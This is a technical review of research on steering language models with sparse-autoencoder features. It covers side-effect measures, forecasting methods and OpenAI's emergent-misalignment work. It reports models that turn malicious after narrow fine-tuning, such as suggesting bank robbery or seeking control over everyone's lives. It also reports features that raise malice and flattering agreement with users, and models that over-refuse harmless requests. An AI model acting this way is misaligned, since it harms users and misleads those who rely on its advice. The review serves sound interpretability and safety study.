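In one study, researchers steered models with directions computed from contrasting examples. They left out SAE features because these had given mixed results in earlier work. One experiment tried to make models answer from a passage in the prompt even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The examples paired each passage with one answer taken from it and another from the model's memory.

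Steering made the models follow the passages more often. They stayed fluent, kept their benchmark accuracy, and still answered well from memory when there was no passage. But irrelevant or misleading passages caused more errors. Ambiguous examples are a more likely cause than damage, which is unlikely because the models kept their general abilities. Every passage in the examples was relevant, so they fitted "use the passage" as well as "use the passage if it is relevant".

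The top contexts of an SAE feature can be ambiguous in the same way, as they were for the feature that fires on "buffers" and "Buffy".

Few researchers have looked for these side effects. Goyal and Daumé review twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general performance, but only two checked a related behaviour, one of them partially, and none checked robustness.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly, with 17 datasets and three models. Their five methods also use contrasting examples instead of SAE features. They steered towards one behaviour at a time, such as making fewer false statements or showing less social bias, and measured changes in all the others. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of those changes:

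entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

Here n is the number of datasets outside the target. With four such datasets, entanglement is 10 if one score changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, and 5 if all four change by 5 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size.

Social behaviours, such as flattery and prolonging conversations, changed most, together with moral and political judgements. The highest entanglement was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning stayed below 2% everywhere, perhaps partly because Siu and colleagues tried to exclude settings that disturbed ordinary answers. (As written, their rule excludes the settings with the smallest disturbance, which is presumably a slip.)

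Steering against answers that contradict the prompt also shifted Gemma-2-2B's political views to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. If both models had learned a connection between accuracy and politics from similar text, their views should have shifted the same way. Overlap between the internal directions for accuracy and politics is a more plausible explanation, since it depends on how each model happens to arrange its directions. The format of the answers could also be responsible, as it was for some of the steering vectors that Tan and colleagues tested.

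The methods these two studies use to measure side effects apply directly to SAE features, but their numerical results do not. Directions built from contrasting examples may mix several features, so their side effects could be broader, but they may also do less general damage. In another experiment, Goyal and Daumé used five methods to steer four models that refused too many harmless requests. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 8 points in 19 of the 20 combinations. By comparison, steering the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered accuracy by 10 points at one strength and 33 at the other. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and the ways of choosing strengths were different.

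### The "toxic persona" feature

A single SAE feature can affect a wide range of behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found one while studying why emergent misalignment happens, in which training on a narrow task can lead a model to give malicious answers in general. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

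In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", Wang et al. trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model and picked the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, then tested the best 40 at 15 strengths. For each feature, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The feature that most strongly produced misaligned answers was tenth in their ranking, and they named it "toxic persona".

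OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) shows some of the web passages on which the feature fired most strongly. In one, German airmen in the Second World War joke about shooting at crowds. In another, from fan fiction, a girl plots to trap a boy into marrying her. In a third, a character boasts about his system for seducing any woman. In chat data, the feature fired on offensive text and on prompts that told the model to play a character without morals. Given one of these character prompts and one ordinary instruction, the feature would be more active on the character prompt about 96% of the time.

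With this feature amplified, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. A prompt offering it one wish produced a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives, and a prompt to design a religion produced one whose core belief was power over others. Subtracting the feature's direction made misaligned models behave better, and almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" because answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

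Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth of these effects to associations the model learned from its training text. The model learned about many kinds of people, each associated with a range of behaviours, so making it more like one kind of person changes that whole range.

### What a reader of the passages could have foreseen

The passages have little in common except their speakers. A careful reader could have predicted from this that steering would change who seems to be speaking, and therefore the answers to questions on almost any subject. The label that a language model helped to write, "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", is less helpful because it would lead a reader to expect insults and quarrels, not business ideas that involve crime.

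Even a careful reader of the passages where the feature fires would not have predicted some of its effects. On a wider set of 179 prompts, steering with the feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not increase factual errors. Nothing in the passages suggests this difference, since a villain might well lie too. Steering also made wrong advice more probable in every dataset of wrong advice that Wang and colleagues used, and made correct advice less probable in nearly all their datasets of correct advice. The subjects included mathematics and car repair, which have little in common with airmen boasting about their attacks.

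It is also easier to explain a feature's effect after seeing it than to predict it. Wang and colleagues selected this feature for its effect and had already seen the steered answers when they read the contexts where it fires. They did not steer every feature that fires on villains' speech, so we don't know how many of those features would make a model misaligned.

Misaligned answers are harder to predict from the contexts of the other nine features that most strongly produced them. Some fire on text that suggests bad behaviour, such as sarcastic advice to do something reckless. But one fires on reflective first-person prose and another on miscellaneous fiction, and hardly anyone would have predicted misalignment from those. Overlap between the features may help explain these effects, because the ten decoder directions are much more similar to each other than random directions are, though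 not identical. The paper does not report removing the toxic persona direction from the first-person feature and steering again, which would show whether the effect remains.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature in a previously well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers traced the features back to a collection of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and people causing harm. Here too, they started from features that produced misaligned answers, but the result makes it less likely that the match between villains' speech and villainous answers is specific to GPT-4o.

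### Broad effects without incoherence

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most fires on instructional web text and on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Amplifying it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. A reader of those contexts could have predicted that amplifying the feature would produce clear, practical advice, and perhaps also that a model answering like a helpful assistant would stop recommending crimes.

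The steering vector was 0.4 times the usual length of the residual stream vector, enough to turn that vector by about 22 degrees if the two are perpendicular. Steering at the same strength with each of the other features that reduced misalignment increased incoherence, so at this strength, whether the text stays coherent depends on the direction. But coherent text does not show that a model's abilities are intact, since Phi-3 Mini remained coherent overall while losing half its accuracy in mathematics.

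One of the ten features that best restored good behaviour fires on grief-filled notices and expressions of deep remorse. In hindsight, a solemn tone might make jokes about robbing banks less likely. But someone who saw only the notices would have expected steering with it to make the model write about death.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a feature with two effects that seem unrelated. It fires most strongly on long political arguments, many of them emotionally charged. Among up to 200 features tested for each effect, it was the strongest both at making a well-behaved model malicious and at making it endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Amplifying it increased malicious behaviour by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The team also plotted the typical range of effects from steering random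 features, a control that most studies of side effects lack.

The feature's top logit lens tokens were a better guide to the result than the subject of the passages. They include "outrage", "screaming", "utterly" and "evil", and the steered model wrote in an aggressive, inflammatory style. Exaggeration may connect the model's aggression with its agreement with users, since a model that overstates everything could be as extravagant in agreeing with a user as in threatening one. A reader who noticed the tone of the political passages might have predicted the aggression, but probably not the agreement.

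## Forecasting the effect before steering

Several teams have proposed measurements that could forecast a feature's steering effect better than its label does. Those that take the least compute need only the SAE's weights. Others need a record of where features fire, one steered pass through the model, or many steered texts. Some forecast whether a feature will steer the model at all, while others forecast how much strength it will need, how far the effect will spread, or what the model will write. Most of the recent methods don't forecast what the model will write, which is what a label is supposed to do.

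### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

If contexts predict effects, an SAE whose features have clear contexts should be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on whole SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

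For each SAE, they averaged two scores over 100 features. To measure interpretability, a language model wrote a label from 15 snippets and then guessed which of 14 new snippets activated the feature. To measure steering, the team amplified the feature and rated the answers as in AxBench, with the label as the concept. They then compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's τ, which without ties is

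τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across the 4,005 pairs formed by the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

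The interpretability score is a rough measure, which may have weakened the correlation. Ten of the 14 test snippets were random, so a judge that picked no snippets would usually score about 71%. But the design could also have created some correlation, because a bad label lowers both scores.

Choosing individual features by interpretability did not help much. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features, the average steering score fell by 35% in Gemma-2-2B and 19% in Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% in Qwen.

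### Δ Token Confidence

The team's alternative, Δ Token Confidence, measures how much a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. For a set of next-token probabilities p, it uses

C_k(p) = −(1/k) Σ log p(i), summed over the k most likely tokens

ΔC_k = C_k(steered) − C_k(unsteered)

Despite the name, a higher C means less confidence. The team amplified each feature by a factor of 10 on the opening "From my experience," and found that k = 1 worked best. The formula then reduces to

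ΔC₁ = log(highest probability before steering / highest probability after steering)

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.2 before steering and a different one has 0.6 afterwards, ΔC₁ is log(1/3), or about −1.1. It would be the same whatever the new token was, whereas the output score counts only tokens from the feature's logit-lens list. Δ Token Confidence can therefore detect a feature like the one for "primary", which makes the model write "school", but it doesn't show which word the model will write.

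Wang and colleagues ranked features by ΔC₁ and took sets from both ends, where the model became much more or much less certain. They steered with each set and kept the best one for each SAE. The table shows the resulting steering scores, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
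| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The abstract gives Δ Token Confidence's improvement over the output score as 52.52%, but the table's figures give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of about 30%. The abstract's figure appears to come from subtracting percentages. Compared with no selection, Δ Token Confidence raised the scores by 146%, 133% and 104%, and the output score raised them by 75%, 70% and 80%. The differences average 52.5 percentage points.

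Even the 30% is probably too high as a measure of forecasting, because the team used steering results to choose among the sets. Some sets contained a single feature, and the best of many small sets will usually beat the average by luck alone. A fair test would set the rule using some features and try it on others. The output score selected better features than the method did in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design.

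After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is an even weaker guide to steering among the features that steer best. But their interpretability score still covered all 100 features of each SAE, while the new steering score covered only the few they kept. That mismatch would weaken the correlation even if clear contexts mattered for those few.

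### Stability and spread

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan tried to forecast how cleanly a feature steers. He took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some activated it barely or not at all.

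The first outcome he measured is effect stability, which is high if the feature changes the logits in the same direction in every passage. If Δ_i is the change in passage i and Δ̄ is the average change over n passages, then

stability = (1/n) Σ cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

An absolute version drops the minus signs, so a feature also counts as stable if it sometimes pushes the logits in opposite directions along the same line.

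Duan measured the other outcome, collateral spread, by passing the steered activations through a second SAE in a later layer and counting the features whose activation changed by more than 0.05. To compare steered features, he divided this count by the size of the change in the logits. Otherwise, a feature could have a low count just because steering it had a weak effect.

He forecast both outcomes from up to 22 numbers that can be computed without steering the feature. Some describe its weights, such as the length of its encoder vector and how crowded its decoder direction is (how similar it is to its nearest neighbours). Others describe how often it fires, which features fire with it, and how large and how concentrated its logit-lens scores are. He fitted a regression to these numbers on some of the features and tested it on the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast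 and measurement, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The baselines use only how often a feature fires or only how strongly it fires.

| Model | Stability: frequency / strength / full set | Features changed: frequency / strength / full set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.30 / 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 / 0.29 / 0.59 | −0.05 / 0.02 / 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.09 / 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.38 |
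| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 / −0.02 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.25 / 0.63 |

Across eight related outcomes, the full set beat the frequency baseline by an average of 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. It beat the strength baseline by an average of 0.25, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.39, respectively. So how strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to its side effects, and measurements that take little compute can predict them considerably better.

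These averages slightly overstate how well the method works when a baseline's forecasts correlate negatively with the measurements. For absolute stability in Gemma, the full set's forecast had a correlation of only 0.03 with the measurement, but this counts as a gain of 0.21 because the strength baseline scored −0.18.

### Why Gemma was harder to predict

Duan checked whether the forecasts of stability merely reflected the size of the effect or the feature's usual activation. After he removed those influences, the correlation for signed stability was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.49 in Pythia, 0.37 in Llama and 0.24 in Gemma. For absolute stability in Gemma, it was 0.01. He notes that Gemma's SAE also has less crowded decoder directions than the other three, and that about 460 features fire along with a typical feature, compared with 35 to 54 in the others.

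Another likely reason is that Gemma's features had very little stability to predict. In a later test, each group of Gemma features had an average signed stability between 0.07 and 0.10. Effects with nothing in common would score about 1/√n over n passages, or 0.06 if the test used all 256 of its passages for each feature.

The steering may have been too weak for Gemma. A vector of length 1 would be about 0.1% of the residual stream's length in Gemma and 3% in Llama, based on Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements of the chat versions. In Gemma, the logit change had a length of about 34, or about 0.07 per token when spread over 256,000 tokens. Rounding errors could matter at that size if the model ran in low precision. Repeating the experiment with steering strengths scaled to each model would show whether Gemma really is less predictable.

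### Choosing cleaner features

To test whether the correlation could help someone choose features, Duan ranked features that had not been used to fit the regression, then steered on new passages with those predicted to be clean and those predicted to be messy.

In GPT-2, the clean group was more stable (0.610 against 0.538) and disturbed fewer later features for the same effect (3.5 against 4.0). In Pythia, the clean group was reliably better only on stability. In Llama, it was reliably better only on spread, disturbing about a quarter fewer later features. Gemma's clean group was 4% better on spread and no better on stability. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE four times as large, the main version of the forecast no longer produced a significant difference on either outcome.

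The best single predictor also differed between models. It was crowding in GPT-2, the size of the logit-lens scores in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder vector in Gemma. Researchers therefore can't apply a rule from GPT-2 to a new model. They would first have to steer a few hundred of that model's features to fit a new regression, and could then forecast the effects before steering only for the remaining features.

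A count of disturbed features also does not show whether the model has become biased or worse at mathematics. A strength of 1 is far below what people normally use, and in GPT-2 the clean group's advantage on spread had already disappeared at a strength of 2.

### Crowded directions need less strength

*Look Before You Steer* tries to forecast how strongly a feature must be steered to increase refusals. The team took features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and steered them at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. They recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points on 100 prompts.

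The main predictor, neighbour density, is the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. It needs only the SAE's weights. A negative correlation in the table means features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less steering strength. A feature counts as easy if a strength of 3 or less is enough. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen easy feature above a randomly chosen hard one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

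| Model and layer | Depth | Features that reached the threshold | Rank correlation with strength needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | 0.610 |
| Same layer, larger SAE | 77% | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | – | −0.125 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | 0.822 |
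| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 98 of 113 | about 0 | – |

Density helps rank features by the steering strength they need, but it predicts the strength itself poorly. A regression on density and two other measures explained almost none of the variation in the strength needed, partly because most features fell on the same few grid values. Still, in the larger Gemma-2-2B SAE, density predicted the ranking better than a steered run did. Density had a correlation of −0.435 with the strength needed, compared with −0.339 for the rise in refusals at a strength of 1.

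The team's explanation is that neighbouring features overlap, so if a feature's neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. Their data support this, since the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard features. If the explanation is right, crowding should help only when the neighbours share the target behaviour, but the team tested only refusal.

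The study also selected features by their behavior, including only those that fired more often on harmful requests and changed the model's output when clamped. The decoder matrix alone would show which features are crowded but not which of them are related to refusal.

### Where crowding fails

Crowding predicted little in the deepest layers. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, steering often made the text incoherent, and the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. *Look Before You Steer* suggests that its fixed steering strengths were effectively about two and a half times as strong there as at layer 22. At layer 36 of the 9B model, nearly half of the features never reached the threshold. The paper describes a signal that fades towards the output, but in the 2B model it was stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20, so depth alone doesn't explain the pattern.

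The result for Qwen3-8B is more troubling. Among the 98 features that reached the threshold, density had no relation to the strength needed. Across all 113, the correlation was +0.275, because the 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be crowded. Density does predict whether a feature is steerable at all, as the abstract says, but the sign is the opposite of Gemma's, so applying the Gemma rule to Qwen would have favoured the features most likely to fail. The team blames the way this SAE was trained, but Llama's SAE came from the same family and had the usual sign.

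Crowded features may also have more side effects, since the neighbours that help with refusal could change other things too. In GPT-2, Duan found that features with crowded directions disturbed more of the later features (rank correlation 0.466). *Look Before You Steer* left side effects for future work. If both findings held in one model, picking features that need little strength would often mean picking ones with more side effects.

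### SAE-Targeted Steering

None of these predictors describes what the model will write. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measure the effect first and describe it using the SAE's features.

They steer Gemma-2-2B with a vector at layer 12, let it write 896 texts of 32 tokens, and then run the finished texts back through the model and the SAE. They do the same for unsteered texts. Subtracting the average activation of every feature gives the effect of the vector:

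y = average activations on steered texts − average activations on unsteered texts

One feature fires on the names of months, but only after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The features that became more active included those for the number two, a space before a number and the last digit of a year. Another feature fires on "say", and steering with it made a feature that fires on "hello" more active. In both cases, the effect could plausibly come next in the contexts where the steered feature fires, as "school" could after "primary".

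The list of changes still requires careful interpretation. The largest change for the month feature, more than three times the next largest, was in a feature that fires on 45% of all tokens and has no clear meaning. Chalnev and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

To forecast the effect of a new vector, they measured the effects of 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE. They set each strength so that the model's loss, its average surprise at text, rose by 0.5. They then rescaled the vectors to length one and fitted a linear map:

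ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector and ŷ is the predicted change in each feature. M has one column per feature, and b contains the changes that tend to happen whatever the vector is. To raise feature j, they take

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖, with λ = 1

and rescale s to length one. M_j is column j of the map, and its direction is the one that the map predicts will raise feature j most. Subtracting Mb counteracts the changes that come with steering in general.

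Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the SAE has two features, "wedding" and "filler". The wedding column of M is (3, 4), the filler column is (1, 0), and b is (0, 1). Rescaled to length one, the wedding column M_j is (0.6, 0.8), and steering with it alone would raise "wedding" by 5 and "filler" by 1.6. Since Mb is (1, 0), the full formula gives (−0.4, 0.8), or about (−0.45, 0.89) after rescaling. Steering with this vector would raise "wedding" by about 2.2 and "filler" by about 0.55, so the effect is weaker but more specific to "wedding".

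The formula doesn't explicitly limit the vector's effects on other features. Chalnev and colleagues think the choice of strengths does this instead. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so it shows only small effects in the data and gets small entries in M. They also tried the pseudoinverse of M, the standard way to solve for a vector that changes one feature and no others, but it did much worse.

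### Results on nine topics

Chalnev and colleagues compared their vectors with the ordinary decoder directions and with average differences between contrasting prompts. They steered the models toward nine subjects or styles, including weddings, London, anger and French, in texts that began with "I think". A judge model rated how well each text matched the target and how coherent it was. Each method's score is the product of these two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1, at the steering strength that worked best for that method.

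| Method | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-9B, average | London, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.006 |
| Difference between prompts | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.048 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.538 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.120 | – | 0.072 |

In the smaller model, the targeted vectors were best on seven of the nine tasks. In the larger model, differences between prompts did better on four tasks and about equally well on a fifth.

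The London results are the most relevant to predicting effects from contexts. Steering with the London feature's decoder direction did not make the model mention London at any strength, while a vector aimed at activating the same feature in the finished text did so easily. A reader could correctly predict from the contexts what to look for in the output, but not which direction would produce it.

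The experiment mainly tests the vectors the map produces, not the accuracy of its predictions for unseen vectors. A map could pick a good direction for weddings and still be badly wrong about the size of the effect or the other features involved. The map also works only for features in the SAE. Both models were base models generating text freely, so its use with chat models needs a separate test.

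### Rankings and descriptions

Only the methods in the last four rows of the table describe what the model will write. The rest rank features, and a user who chose a feature by its rank would still need a label to know what it is for.

| Method | What it needs | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour density | Weights | Order of the strengths needed |
| Interpretability score | Activations | Little about steering |
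| Duan's regression | Weights and activations, plus steered runs on other features | Stability and spread |
| Output score | Weights and one steered pass | Whether the listed tokens will appear |
| Δ Token Confidence | One steered pass, then tests to choose a set | Which features may steer well |
| Logit lens | Weights | Likely tokens |
| Reading the contexts and what follows them | Activations | Subject, or what comes next |
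| Labels from changed logits (TokenChange) | 32 steered prompts | Likely tokens, including effects of later layers |
| Measured feature effects (Chalnev and colleagues) | Hundreds of steered texts | Features that become active in the output |

Chalnev and colleagues used about 470 million tokens of steered text to measure the effects of all 16,384 features. Measuring a single feature takes only about 29,000 tokens, so someone interested in one feature has little reason to rely on a ranking.

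### A procedure for one feature

The month feature shows how these methods could fit together. The numbers below are suggestions, except where they come from the studies above.

1. Collect contexts from the whole range of activations and keep about 20 tokens after the point where the feature fires. Here the feature fires on "January" in "1st of January", and a year often follows.

2. Before steering, write down the competing predictions. The label "months" predicts more names of months. The text after the month predicts more years. Also list behaviours that should stay the same, such as accuracy on a set of general questions.

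3. Look at the logit lens and at the labels of the nearest decoder directions. If a close neighbour fires on people's ages, add ages to the list of possible side effects.

4. Fix the test in advance. Choose 20 openings that have nothing to do with dates and several strengths, including one that raises the loss by 0.5. Decide what to count, such as the share of texts with the name of a month and the share with a four-digit year, and how large a difference would confirm each prediction.

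5. Generate 100 texts at each strength with the feature amplified, and 100 without steering. Do the same with several random directions of equal length, with a feature that fires on months in other settings, and with a written instruction to mention dates. The random directions show what any push of that size does. The other month feature shows whether the effect is specific to this one, and the instruction shows which changes come with the subject itself.

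6. Have someone who does not know which texts are which do the counting. If 40 of 100 steered texts contain a year and 10 of 100 control texts do, the difference is 30 points with a standard error of about 6. Texts that share an opening are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

7. Report every strength and every prediction, including the ones that failed.

Chalnev and colleagues have already shown that steering this feature produces the digits of years, so the prediction from the following text would probably be more accurate than the one from the label. But one hand-picked feature is weak evidence, and repeating the steps on 50 random features would show how often the text that follows a feature's contexts gives a better forecast than the label.
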